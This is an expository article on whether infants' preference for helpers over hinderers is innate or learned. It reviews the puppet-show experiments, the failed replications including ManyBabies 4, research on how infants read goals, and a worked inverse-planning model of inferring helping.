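# Is early social evaluation innate or learned? Infants, helpers and hinderers

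## The helper and hinderer experiments and the dispute over their origin

Early social evaluation is the tendency of infants to like or dislike an agent because of how it treated someone else. Developmental psychologists study it mostly with short puppet shows. One character, the protagonist, tries to do something and fails. A second character, the helper, furthers the protagonist's goal, and a third, the hinderer, blocks it. The infant then chooses between the helper and the hinderer. Several laboratories have reported that babies in their first year choose the helper, but others have run much the same shows and found no preference.

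The experiments bear on an old dispute about the origins of human morality. Nativists, who hold that some mental abilities are innate, take infants' choice of the helper as a sign that people are born with the beginnings of a moral sense, or at least with built-in knowledge of social agents. Other psychologists think infants learn the preference from events that occur together, from their own attempts to do things and from their caregivers. Writers use "innate" in several senses. In the sense that matters most to this dispute, an ability is innate if a child does not acquire it by learning from relevant experience. Such an ability could still appear only months after birth.

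### The hill scene

J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, then all at Yale University, started this line of research with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), a short paper in *Nature*. They tested infants of 6 and 10 months. The fullest account of the staging is in *Three-month-olds show a negativity bias in their social evaluations* (2010), for which they used the same hill with younger babies.

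The infant sat in a seat or on a parent's lap, facing a small stage with a green hill on a white background. The characters were wooden blocks about 9 centimetres across, with googly eyes. When the curtain rose, a red circle, the "climber", lay at the foot of the hill. It climbed to a plateau a third of the way up, danced there for two seconds, and then tried twice to climb the steep part, sliding back each time. On its third attempt, either the helper came up from below and bumped it to the top, or the hinderer came down from above and bumped it back to the bottom. A blue square and a yellow triangle played these two parts. The experimenters swapped the parts between infants so that a preference for a colour or shape could not produce the result.

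Each show lasted eleven seconds, and helping and hindering shows alternated until the infant habituated, meaning that its looking declined. Repeating the shows gave the infant time to take them in and allowed researchers to measure its interest in something new. After the helper or hinderer had left the stage, an observer timed how long the infant kept looking, until it looked away for two seconds or until thirty seconds had passed. Hamlin and her colleagues stopped the shows once the infant's total looking time over three consecutive trials was less than half its total over the first three, or after fourteen trials.

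In the reaching test that followed, an experimenter who did not know which character was which put the helper and the hinderer within the infant's reach, and the first one the infant touched counted as its choice. All twelve 6-month-olds and 14 of the sixteen 10-month-olds chose the helper. This result from 28 infants was taken so seriously because, if babies reached at random, all twelve 6-month-olds would choose the helper in only about one in 4,000 experiments.

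When an infant chooses the helper over the hinderer, it is unclear whether the infant likes the helper or dislikes the hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom therefore also paired each character with a neutral one, which neither helped nor hindered. Infants of both ages chose the helper over the neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. Nearly every infant chose this way in both comparisons, so the reaching test could not show whether attraction or aversion was stronger.

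The two age groups differed on another measure, looking time. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so after habituation the researchers showed the protagonist approaching either the helper or the hinderer. The 10-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, while the 6-month-olds looked equally long at both events. Explaining the study for lay readers in Scientific American's *Origins of Morality*, Jason Goldman suggested that the younger infants have a preference of their own but cannot yet work out that the protagonist should share it. That is a reasonable guess, but equal looking is weak evidence that they lack this ability, since the measure may not detect it.

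During the shows, infants looked about equally long after helping and after hindering. From this, Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022), in *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, conclude that infants do not seem to expect strangers to help each other, and that their choice of the helper is unlikely to come from having paid more attention to one kind of show.

### Three-month-olds, the ball and the box

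Younger babies have had less time to learn, so Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom went on to test 3-month-olds. Babies of that age cannot reach reliably, so the researchers used a method called preferential looking. They held up the two characters side by side for thirty seconds and recorded which one the infant watched longer.

Looking longer at a character does not necessarily mean liking it, so the researchers checked the measure against old videotapes of eleven of the 6-month-olds from 2007. Ten of the eleven had looked longer at the helper before reaching for it. This is reassuring but limited, because all eleven had chosen the helper, and the tapes could not show whether a baby who reached for the hinderer would also have looked longer at the hinderer.

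Twelve 3-month-olds saw the hill scene. They watched the helper for 13.1 seconds on average and the hinderer for 6.2, and ten of the twelve watched the helper longer. Another twelve saw an inanimate control, in which the red circle that had been the protagonist had no eyes and never moved by itself, so there was nobody to help or hinder. One character pushed the circle up the hill and the other pushed it down. These infants watched the upward pusher for 7.9 seconds and the downward pusher for 10.9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

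This control counts against the simple idea that babies like things that push upwards. Hamlin and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show which feature of the protagonist matters, because they had removed its eyes and its goal-directed movement together. The two shows were also only loosely matched. In the control, the pusher moved the circle smoothly along the whole slope, whereas the climber had struggled, slid back and been bumped partway.

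A second experiment added the neutral character, which followed the path of the helper or the hinderer without touching the protagonist. Twelve infants who had seen the hinderer and the neutral character looked at the hinderer for 2.9 seconds and the neutral character for 12.3. Another twelve, who had seen the helper and the neutral character, looked at them for almost equal times, 8.2 and 8.6 seconds. At 3 months, infants avoided the hinderer but did not favour the helper over the neutral character. Hamlin and colleagues called this a negativity bias and connected it with the greater weight that adults give to bad conduct. The groups were small, however. Ten of twelve infants preferred the neutral character to the hinderer and six of twelve preferred the helper to the neutral character. Those two counts did not differ significantly when compared directly, although the looking times did.

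A preference for the helper in one scene could depend on a physical detail of that scene, so Hamlin and Wynn (2011) staged two new scenes with animal puppets. In the ball scene, the protagonist loses hold of a ball; the helper gives it back and the hinderer takes it away. Five-month-olds reached for the helper, and 3-month-olds looked at it longer. In the box scene, the protagonist tries to open a box with a toy inside. The helper opens the lid and the hinderer slams it shut. Both 5- and 9-month-olds reached for the helper.

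Both scenes also had an inanimate control, in which a mechanical claw replaced the protagonist. Infants showed no preference between a puppet that gave the claw a ball and one that took the ball from it, and the box scene with a claw gave the same result. Pushing up a hill, handing over a ball and lifting a lid have little in common as movements, but each furthers somebody's goal. Woo and colleagues see this consistency as a main reason to think that infants respond to the social meaning of the acts.

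### How well the finding has held up

The argument from several scenes depends on a reliable result in each scene, and other laboratories have had trouble replicating the box and hill results. In the original box study, 75% of the 9-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, repeated it twice with different experimenters, the first time following the published method as closely as they could. They got 62.5% and 50%, neither significantly different from chance. FORRT, an open-research network, also lists a mixed replication from 2018 and a failed one from 2026 on its page *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*. In the 2026 study, by Rimol and colleagues, 58% of 24 Norwegian infants and 57% of 30 Javanese infants chose the helper, again no better than chance.

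Samples of this size provide little evidence on their own. If two in three infants preferred the helper, a study of 24 infants would still fail to reach statistical significance more often than not. Results of 57% to 62% are therefore compatible with either a modest preference or none, but they are harder to reconcile with the nearly unanimous choices reported in 2007.

*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports an attempt to replicate the hill experiment with help from the original laboratory. Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo supplied animated videos of the scene, and Hamlin watched recordings of 24 pilot sessions and suggested changes. Testing began only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to her own. Of 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, 16 reached for the helper and 16 for the hinderer. If the true rate of choosing the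 helper were two in three, 16 or fewer infants would do so in only about 4% of samples of this size.

The study departed from the original in three ways. The infants were older, they watched a screen instead of live puppets, and they saw six shows each instead of continuing until habituation. Their looking fell by only 22%, so some of them may not have seen enough. But Schlingloff and colleagues found that infants whose looking had declined more were no more likely to choose the helper. Woo and Hamlin had also used the same videos and the same fixed number of shows in their own laboratory, where 23 of 32 infants chose the helper. A 2018 meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian pooled 26 published and unpublished studies of reaching. It found that about two in three infants chose the prosocial character, and that effects were larger in studies by Hamlin and her collaborators than in those by independent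 laboratories.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run studies together. For its fourth project, ManyBabies 4, Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old in 37 laboratories on five continents (*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 2025). They preregistered their plan, and every laboratory followed the same procedure. Some infants saw the hill scene with a helper and a hinderer. The others saw a nonsocial version, in which the same characters pushed an inanimate object up or down. All the infants then chose by reaching.

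The analysis included 567 infants. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In the nonsocial condition, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither rate differed significantly from chance or from the other. If the true rate were two in three, a sample of several hundred infants would hardly ever produce a figure of 49%. The loss of 451 infants is large but not far from what is usual in this research. In their first experiment with 3-month-olds, Hamlin and colleagues excluded 16 babies and kept 24.

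In their *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025), Lucca and her colleagues reported no main effect of habituation on infants' choices across both conditions. The article had first stated that infants who habituated chose the helper, or the upward pusher in the nonsocial condition, more often than infants who did not (53.29% against 49.21%). A defender of the original finding could have used that difference to argue that the infants who did not habituate had not followed the show and had obscured a real preference in the overall result. The correction withdrew the statement because the effect was limited to the nonsocial condition, where nobody receives help. The study's conclusions did not change.

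Lucca and her colleagues count their result as evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill scene. They do not conclude that infants are incapable of social evaluation, and they did not test the ball or the box. They say the effect may be weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop. Other results from the hill scene give some reason to doubt later development, since Schlingloff and colleagues found no preference at 15 months and, according to their review, Cowell and Decety found no significant preference between 12 and 24 months. Later development fits the ball scene better. For that scene, the same review lists one team that found a preference in children of 1 to 3 years, and another that found a weaker one at 15 to 18 months and none in younger infants.

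Hamlin and her collaborators still defend the finding. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants online in three preregistered experiments with the ball scene. They chose the ball because the 2018 meta-analysis had found a larger effect with it than with the box. In the first experiment, the infants looked longer at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. But when a puppet behaved out of character in one of five shows, the results were mixed if the odd act came last, and the preference disappeared if it came first.

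Woo and colleagues also argue that the overall preference remains robust in meta-analyses that take the failed replications into account, but the main one they cite dates from 2018, before both the study by Schlingloff and colleagues and ManyBabies 4. Their own positive result is evidence for the preference, but it comes from members of the original group and measures looking, while the large failed replication measured reaching. The 2007 hill result now looks doubtful, at least at the size first reported. The ball scene has better support, but nobody has yet tested it on the scale of ManyBabies 4.

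### Three questions that the debate often merges

Whether infants prefer helpers at all is a question about behaviour, so more and better experiments can answer it. The answer may well depend on the infant's age, the scene, and whether the infant shows a preference by looking or by reaching.

Such a preference may not be moral. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom claimed only that it shares one crucial component with moral judgement, which is that the infant is a bystander whom neither character has helped or harmed. But the infant could still be acting only out of self-interest, because someone who is good to others is likely to be a good partner.

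The remaining question is whether infants learn the preference. The 2007 paper called the capacity "universal and unlearned", in a passage that HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People* quoted at the time, and Hamlin later gave her review *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013) the subtitle "Evidence for an innate moral core". Knowing whether the preference is learned would not settle whether it is moral. Evolution could have given infants an unlearned preference that is purely self-interested, and children could learn a truly moral one. The failed replications do not decide between the two accounts either, but they leave both with less early behaviour to explain. They weaken the nativist case more, because it relies heavily on how early the preference appears.

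Nativists argue that the preference comes from a moral core, a set of unlearned abilities to understand and evaluate morally relevant acts. Woo, Tan and Hamlin count this moral core as part of core knowledge, a small set of early, specialised systems for representing things such as objects, number, agents and social beings. On this view, teaching and experience later extend the moral core rather than create it. The strongest evidence would therefore come from the youngest babies, which is why researchers have gone on to test newborns.

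On the learning account, ordinary experience is enough to explain the results. One possibility is association learning, in which infants learn that things occur together without representing any goals or intentions. Babies might simply like whichever character they have seen alongside a bouncing protagonist, as Scarf and colleagues proposed in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). Alternatively, infants might generalise from their own lives. Woo and colleagues grant that by 6 months infants have presumably tried and failed to get things, been helped or obstructed, and felt pleasure or displeasure as a result.

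## How infants see actions as aimed at goals

Pushing a climber up a hill helps if the climber is trying to get up, but hinders if it is trying to get down. An infant who likes the helper for helping must therefore have some idea of what the protagonist is trying to do. Nativists assume that infants have this understanding, and so do those who think that infants generalise from their own experience of being helped and obstructed. Association learning doesn't require it, because an infant can link a character with a pleasant event without knowing what anybody was trying to do. If infants' choices depend on the protagonist's goal, that counts against association learning, the simplest learning account, but not against learning in general.

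### Action, goal and constraints

The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra developed an influential account of how infants recognise goals. They propose that infants take a "teleological stance", reading an action as an efficient means to a goal, given the physical constraints. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) describes this stance as a way of relating an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation, which are connected by the principle of rational action. In the version of the principle given in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998), a goal explains an action only if the observer sees that action as the most justifiable way of reaching the goal under the constraints.

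In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used a computer animation to test whether infants see actions as aimed at goals. A small circle approached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenters took the rectangle away and showed two new events. In one, the small circle jumped as before, although nothing was in its way. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was the familiar movement. If they had learned only how the circle moves, they should have looked longer at the straight path.

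According to the teleological stance, the goal is to reach the large circle and the rectangle is an obstacle, so jumping is the shortest route available. When the obstacle disappears, the goal stays the same but the shortest route is now a straight line. An infant who understands the action this way expects the straight line and is surprised by an unnecessary jump. A control group saw the small circle jump from the start with nothing between it and the large one. Because that jump was never efficient, it gave these infants no reason to expect the straight path, and they did not look longer at the jump in the test. Csibra and Gergely report that 9-month-olds also expect the straight path once the obstacle has gone.

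Since efficiency ties the three elements together, an infant who knows two of them can work out the third. Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, go through the possibilities:

- From the goal and the constraints, infants predict the action, as they do when the rectangle disappears.
- From the action and the constraints, they infer the goal. By 10 to 12 months they can do this even for an action that is unfinished, partly hidden or unsuccessful.
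- From the action and the goal, they infer the constraints. One-year-olds who see an agent jump on its way to its goal infer that there is a barrier, even when they cannot see one.

In *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, an independent team, Wagner and Carey (2005), also concluded that infants can work out the rational ending of a goal-directed movement.

In the hill scene, the infant has to infer the climber's goal, and the climber's own attempts all fail. Csibra and Gergely have evidence for the teleological stance from about 6 months, but their evidence that infants understand failed actions starts at 10 to 12 months. Hamlin and her colleagues reported preferences at 6 months and at 3 months. Their infants may have had an easier task, because every helping show ended with the climber at the top, and an infant could take that as the goal. There is little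 independent evidence that infants recognize goals at 3 months, though Csibra and Gergely cite a study by Luo in which 3-month-olds attributed a goal to a non-human agent.

Csibra and Gergely argue that even if infants only expect things to take the shortest path, they are already treating the end point as a goal, because a path can only be the shortest path to somewhere. They add that infants do not judge efficiency by length alone. Infants treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient, and they do not always favour a short route if the agent would have to squeeze through a narrow gap. Young infants know little about what different bodies can do, so they seem to rely on rough guides such as distance and number of steps. As a result, they may sometimes expect a person to make a physically impossible movement because it would be the most efficient one.

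Csibra and Gergely argue that infants can see the small circle's action as aimed at a goal without attributing wants or beliefs to it. An adult might say that the circle wants to reach the large one and believes that the rectangle is solid, but an infant need only represent the obstacle that is there now and the contact that will come later. In their view, children build an understanding of minds on top of this simpler system. They need that understanding when someone acts on a false belief, because the action doesn't make sense given the real situation. In 1998 Csibra and Gergely proposed testing their account with autistic children, who have a specific difficulty with tasks that require them to attribute mental states. If seeing goals depended on attributing mental states, these children should fail the jumping-circle task too. Csibra and Gergely expected them to pass, but nobody had yet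 run the study.

If they are right, an infant could recognise that the climber's movements lead towards the top without thinking that the climber wants to get there. The infant could then tell a helpful push from an unhelpful one, but would need more than this to recognise that the helper meant well.

### Reaching for one toy and not the other

Amanda Woodward tested goal reading differently in an experiment published in 1998. Infants watched an actor reach for and grasp one of two toys that stood side by side. Once the infants had habituated, the experimenter swapped the toys, and the actor reached either to the old place for the new toy or to the new place for the old toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the actor grasped the new toy. If they had noticed only where the arm went, they should have looked longer when it took a new path. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe how other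 researchers have since extended the method to agents that pick the object up and agents that move to it with their whole body.

The 1995 study tested whether infants would expect a circle to take a new route to its only possible destination once an obstacle was gone. In Woodward's experiment, the actor could reach either toy equally easily, so infants had to infer her goal from which toy she chose, not from the efficiency of her reach. Woodward's experiment therefore tests whether infants link a hand to a particular object, which they could do without considering whether the reach was efficient.

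Infants could perhaps also respond this way without any notion of a goal, because they had seen the hand and the toy together many times. Woodward argues against this in a later review. Infants respond differently when the action is ambiguous, and their response to unfamiliar events depends on signs that the agent is alive or that the movement has a goal. Repeated contact alone would not produce these differences.

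Csibra and Gergely accept that infants can use choice as well as efficiency to identify a goal, and they cite evidence that infants apply a single concept of a goal in both cases. Infants who have worked out a goal from the efficiency of an action use that goal to predict which of two objects the agent will choose next. When the two kinds of information conflict, infants tend to rely more on efficiency.

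### Where the climber is looking

The studies of circles and hands show that infants can read goals, but not that they use this ability when choosing between a helper and a hinderer. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) tested the connection by changing the climber's eyes. In the original hill scene, the climber's pupils were fixed so that it always looked towards the summit. Scarf and colleagues had made their own version to test whether bouncing explained the preference. Their climber's loose pupils slid down under gravity, so it looked downhill for much of the show.

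Hamlin first showed 48 infants aged 6 to 11 months videos from one of the two laboratories. The helper was the choice of 20 of the 24 infants who saw the original videos, but only 9 of the 24 who saw the videos by Scarf and colleagues, although the climber bounced at the top in both. Hamlin acknowledged that the two sets differed in other ways. In the videos by Scarf and colleagues, the climber moved at a steady speed instead of struggling and kept moving up between the helper's bumps, as if it could climb the slope alone.

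She therefore filmed new shows that differed only in the climber's gaze and in whether the climber bounced at the top and tumbled at the bottom. When the climber looked uphill and did not bounce, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. When its pupils were loose and it bounced, 12 of 25 chose the helper. Bouncing was neither necessary nor sufficient for the preference. Across both experiments, infants preferred the helper only when the climber looked towards the top.

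| The climber's gaze | Bounce after being helped | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed uphill (original videos) | Yes | 20 of 24 |
| Fixed uphill (new videos) | No | 19 of 25 |
| Loose pupils (videos by Scarf and colleagues) | Yes | 9 of 24 |
| Loose pupils (new videos) | Yes | 12 of 25 |

This is good evidence that bouncing isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that infants had worked out a goal. The difference between the two new shows only just reached statistical significance. Hamlin also excluded 34 infants from the two conditions with loose pupils and 19 from the two with uphill gaze, many because they became fussy. In the new shows, infants watched the helping events for longer when the climber looked uphill, so perhaps the loose-eyed climber was simply less engaging. However, Hamlin found that infants who watched more were no more likely to choose the helper.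 The large ManyBabies study has since found no preference in the hill scene, so an independent laboratory would need to confirm the effect of gaze.

The teleological stance also doesn't easily explain the result. In both new shows the climber slowed down on the way up and sped up on the way down, as though it were struggling and falling. Infants attribute goals to boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen, so these movements might have been enough to convey the climber's goal. Hamlin suggests that gaze may be a stronger sign of a goal than movement is. Alternatively, eyes pointing downhill may have contradicted the movement, in which case a climber with no eyes would convey its goal better than one that looks the wrong way. Hamlin proposed testing characters without eyes. In a different scene, which Woo and colleagues review, 10-month-olds avoided an animated shape that had rammed another,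 though neither had eyes.

### Opening the right box

In a 2023 study, Brandon Woo and Elizabeth Spelke of Harvard University linked infants' evaluation of helpers to their understanding of goals in another way. They used a change in how children understand two-step actions. When someone opens a box and takes out a toy, toddlers and older infants understand that the person wanted the toy. Younger infants are more likely to think the person wanted to open the box. If children judge helpers by the goal they attribute to the protagonist, the two age groups should disagree about who is helping.

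A bear puppet repeatedly tried and failed to open one of two boxes, which held different toys. Two rabbits took turns helping it lift the lid, and each time the bear then grasped the toy inside. After six of these shows, a pair of hands swapped the toys while the rabbits were present. One rabbit then opened the box the bear had struggled with, which now held the other toy, while the other rabbit opened the second box, which now held the toy the bear had grasped. These last shows stopped as soon as the box was open, so the children didn't see the bear react or take anything.

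Of 24 toddlers aged 15 months, 21 reached for the rabbit that had opened the box with the bear's toy. Of 24 infants aged 8 months, 20 reached for the rabbit that had opened the original box.

Movement alone cannot easily explain why the two groups disagreed. Some researchers have proposed that infants prefer helpers because a helper moves like the protagonist or along with it, as when it follows the climber up the hill. In this study, both rabbits lifted a lid in the same way, and both had earlier lifted one together with the bear. The bear did not bounce or celebrate at the end for either rabbit. Both age groups saw the same events, so any difference in their choices must come from how the children interpreted them.

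Imitation could still explain the younger group's choice, since the rabbit they preferred had opened the same box that the bear had tried to open. Woo and Spelke therefore showed other 8-month-olds a bear that took its toy directly from an open box. The hands swapped the toys and closed the boxes, and the rabbits then opened them as before. The pandemic had stopped laboratory visits, so the researchers tested these infants by video call and measured looking instead of reaching. The infants looked longer at the rabbit that had opened the box with the bear's toy (12.3 seconds versus 8.7). Their preference had reversed when the bear's goal was easier to see, though the rabbits' actions were the same.

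In a final experiment, the rabbits left the stage after opening the boxes, so they did not seem to want the toy for themselves. Children of both ages still preferred the rabbit that had given the bear access to its toy, but they spent only about 57% of their looking time on it, compared with 43% on the other rabbit.

These experiments rule out matching movements more convincingly than they rule out association learning. Infants who had merely linked the bear with the toy might favour the rabbit that brought the toy back into view, and those who had linked the bear with the box might favour the rabbit that opened that box. But an association account would still have to explain why 8-month-olds linked the bear with the box after seeing the bear take hold of the toy six times. Woo and Spelke also point out that the infants may have judged the rabbits by the results for the bear, without considering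 the rabbits' intentions.

Their findings also suggest that the 5- and 9-month-olds who preferred the helper in the 2011 box scene may have thought the protagonist wanted the box open, not the toy inside it.

### Unlearned goal reading and learned evaluation

Suppose infants have the teleological stance without having learned it, but have no inborn liking for helpers. They could still see that the helper moves the climber toward its goal. From being helped and obstructed themselves, they might come to like people who further their goals, and then characters who further someone else's. This preference could appear early, without moral teaching, and it would depend on the protagonist's goal. Nativists cite these features as evidence that the evaluation is innate, but in this case infants would have learned it.

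Conversely, infants could have an innate liking for those who further others' goals but be unable to apply it until they learn to recognise goals. Woo and Spelke's results are compatible with this. The 8- and 15-month-olds preferred different rabbits, but each group preferred the one that furthered the goal it had probably attributed to the bear. How infants interpret goals changes between these ages, while the rule "like whoever furthers the goal" may stay the same. The study does not show whether children learn that rule.

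Researchers also disagree about how much of infants' ability to see goals in actions is unlearned. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) contrasts the teleological stance with a "narrow scope" view, on which infants of 6 and 9 months attribute goals only to very familiar actions such as grasping. The narrow view leaves more room for learning from experience, but infants' readiness to attribute goals to boxes and moving shapes counts against it. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) argues that infants can understand reaching before they can reach for things themselves. Csibra and Gergely also leave a good deal to learning. Infants may learn which actions usually lead to which results, or use their own skills to interpret what others do, and their judgements of efficiency improve as they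 find out how bodies move.

Even if infants' ability to recognize goals is entirely unlearned, an innate moral core would still need separate evidence. Woo and colleagues list agents among the established domains of core knowledge and offer the moral core as a possible addition. In the 1995 study, an infant could predict that the small circle would take the straight path. The infant need not have cared whether the circle arrived, or liked or disliked anyone who got in its way.

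## How an observer infers helping from costs and rewards

A character that bumps the climber to the top of the hill may have wanted to help, or it may have wanted to reach the top itself and found the climber in its way. An observer who knows the climber's goal can see that the bump furthered that goal, but still has to infer what the other character wanted. Cognitive scientists have built mathematical models of this inference. The models start with an assumption about how agents choose their actions and use it to work backward from what an agent did to what it wanted.

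### What effort reveals about value

Psychologists call the assumption the naive utility calculus. According to it, people expect an agent to choose the action whose reward most exceeds its cost. If R(S) is the reward of reaching a state S, and C(A) is the cost of an action A that leads there, the utility U of the action is:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

The calculus is "naive" because it describes how ordinary people think about each other, whether or not they actually choose this way. An observer who takes the teleological stance only has to relate an action to a goal, not judge how much the agent values it. With the utility calculus, the observer can also infer how much an agent values a goal from the costs the agent will accept to reach it. Someone who will walk an hour to one bakery but not ten minutes to another presumably likes the distant one better.

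Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants reason like this. In their first animation, a circle set off towards a square or a triangle, and a barrier fell in its path. The circle jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped the medium barrier to reach the triangle and turned back only at a high one. The circle reached both characters equally often, so the number of visits did not show which one it preferred. In the test, the square and the triangle stood at equal distances on level ground, and the circle went to one of them. The infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when it chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle, as if they had expected it to choose the character it had worked harder to reach.

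The agent also jumps farther and faster over a higher barrier, so infants might have been responding to distance or speed instead of effort. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness, and then with gaps of different width, which required no extra climbing. In each experiment, infants looked longer when the agent chose the character it had made less effort for. Across all three experiments, the 80 infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the agent made this choice and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other character.

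Before the gap experiment, the infants saw a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter, so they may have seen a wide gap as dangerous rather than tiring to cross. Liu and colleagues list risk among the costs that researchers have yet to test. They also compared several computational models and found that only a model with general quantities for cost and reward could account for all their results as well as earlier findings on how infants understand actions.

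Ten-month-olds cannot jump over trenches, so they did not learn how much effort such a jump takes by making one. But they have lifted their arms, struggled to keep their balance and watched other people move, and Liu and colleagues say infants might have learned to weigh costs against rewards from experiences like these. They state that their studies do not address the origins of this ability. In Medical Xpress' *Ten-month-old infants determine the value of a goal from how hard someone* (2017), Ullman also left open whether infants start with a blank slate, a rudimentary understanding of goals and beliefs, or the whole system built in.

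### Working backwards from an action

An agent that plans goes from what it wants to what it does. An observer sees only what the agent does and has to go the other way, which is why modellers call the inference "inverse planning". They calculate it with Bayes' rule:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

The term on the left is the probability that the agent has certain rewards and costs, given the action the observer saw. To find it, the observer multiplies two numbers. The likelihood, P(A | R, C), is how probable the action would be if the agent had those rewards and costs. The prior, P(R, C), is how probable the observer thought those rewards and costs were before seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying the two numbers for each possible set of rewards and costs, the observer scales the results to add up to 1.

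In 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to agents that care how others fare. In their model, the protagonist has an ordinary goal, such as reaching a flower, and the other agent's reward depends on the protagonist's. In simplified form, the other agent's utility is:

U(action) = r × (the protagonist's expected utility) − C(action)

The weight r is positive for a helper, negative for a hinderer and zero for an indifferent agent. The further r is from zero, the more the protagonist's utility matters to the agent relative to its own costs. The protagonist's utility is "expected" because the agent cannot be sure what will happen next, so it averages over the possibilities using its understanding of how the protagonist plans.

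The formula does not include specific actions such as pushing, lifting or opening. An agent can therefore help by shoving the protagonist forward, clearing a boulder from its path or stepping aside, as long as the protagonist ends up better off. An observer who reasons this way can recognise unfamiliar kinds of help.

Agents in the model sometimes make mistakes. The probability that an agent chooses an action is proportional to the exponential of the action's utility, so the best action is the most likely one but is not certain. Ullman and colleagues multiply the utility by a constant that determines how reliably agents choose the best action. The example below sets this constant to 1.

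### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, the climber's expected utility is 9 if another character pushes it up, 1 if the character leaves it alone and 0 if the character pushes it down. Pushing in either direction has a cost of 1 for the character, and doing nothing has a cost of 0. The observer considers whether the character is a helper (r = 0.5), indifferent (r = 0) or a hinderer (r = −0.5).

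For a helper, the utility of pushing the climber up is 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 3.5. The utility of leaving it alone is 0.5, and the utility of pushing it down is −1. The exponentials of these utilities are about 33.1, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 35.1, so a helper pushes the climber up with a probability of 33.1 / 35.1, or 0.94. The same calculation for the other possibilities gives this table.

| Type of character | Pushes up | Does nothing | Pushes down |
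|---|---|---|---|
| Helper (r = 0.5) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent (r = 0) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Hinderer (r = −0.5) | 0.004 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Now the observer sees one push up. If the three possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the character is a helper becomes 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.21 + 0.004), or 0.81.

An observer who expects most characters to be indifferent needs more evidence to infer helping. Suppose the prior is 0.05 for helping, 0.90 for indifference and 0.05 for hindering. The probability of helping is then 0.20 after one push up, 0.52 after two and 0.83 after three. After six it is above 0.99, if the observer treats each push as a separate choice. Infants in the original experiments chose only after habituation, so their choices are weak evidence of how strongly they expected help at the beginning.

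Unlike a weak prior, a prior of exactly zero can never rise, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. An infant who never considers that one agent might care about another's success cannot discover it by updating in this way, however many pushes it sees. Nativists can therefore argue that infants need some prior idea of helping before they can learn from the evidence. But the infant only needs to be able to consider the idea, not to favour it, and might have built it from simpler ideas about goals and agents. Nativists and learning theorists could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about where the 0.05 prior came from.

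The formula also explains why researchers run inanimate controls. An object without goals has no utility to raise or lower, so a helper, a hinderer and an indifferent character would be equally likely to push it up. Seeing the push would therefore not change the observer's beliefs about the character.

Hindering can be harder to recognise than helping. Starting from equal priors, one push down raises the probability of hindering only to 0.63. The climber was going to fail anyway, so pushing it down does little further harm and is hardly worth a hinderer's effort. The 3-month-olds in the hill scene showed the opposite imbalance, avoiding the hinderer but not favouring the helper. If they made an inference of this kind, they either assumed different values or reacted more strongly to bad conduct than to good.

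### How the model compares with adults' judgements

Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 20 adults. The adults watched two agents, Small and Large, move around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. Small wanted one of these objects. Large might also want an object, or it might want to help or hinder Small. Large could push Small around and move a boulder. The researchers made 24 videos, stopped each one at several points and had the adults choose each agent's most likely goal from a list.

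Ullman and colleagues also tested whether people might recognise helping by how it looks, without reasoning about plans. They built a rival model from ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and how it was changing. Overall, the two models matched adults' judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. The cue model was slightly better at inferring which object Large wanted, but much worse at telling helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. After being fitted to videos without a moving boulder, it also transferred badly to videos with one, where its correlation was only 0.42.

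The adults' judgments differed from the inverse planning model's in one video, where Small was already at the entrance to the room with the flower when Large came up behind, pushed it one step closer and went off to the tree. The adults took this as strong evidence of helping. In the model it is not, because Small hardly needed the push and Large could have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help someone towards a goal that the person will probably never reach. Such help adds almost nothing to the person's expected reward, so under the formula, a helper has little reason to offer it. The adults also had "help" and "hinder" on their list of answers, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have described the scenes this way unprompted.

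### Helpers that know what the protagonist wants

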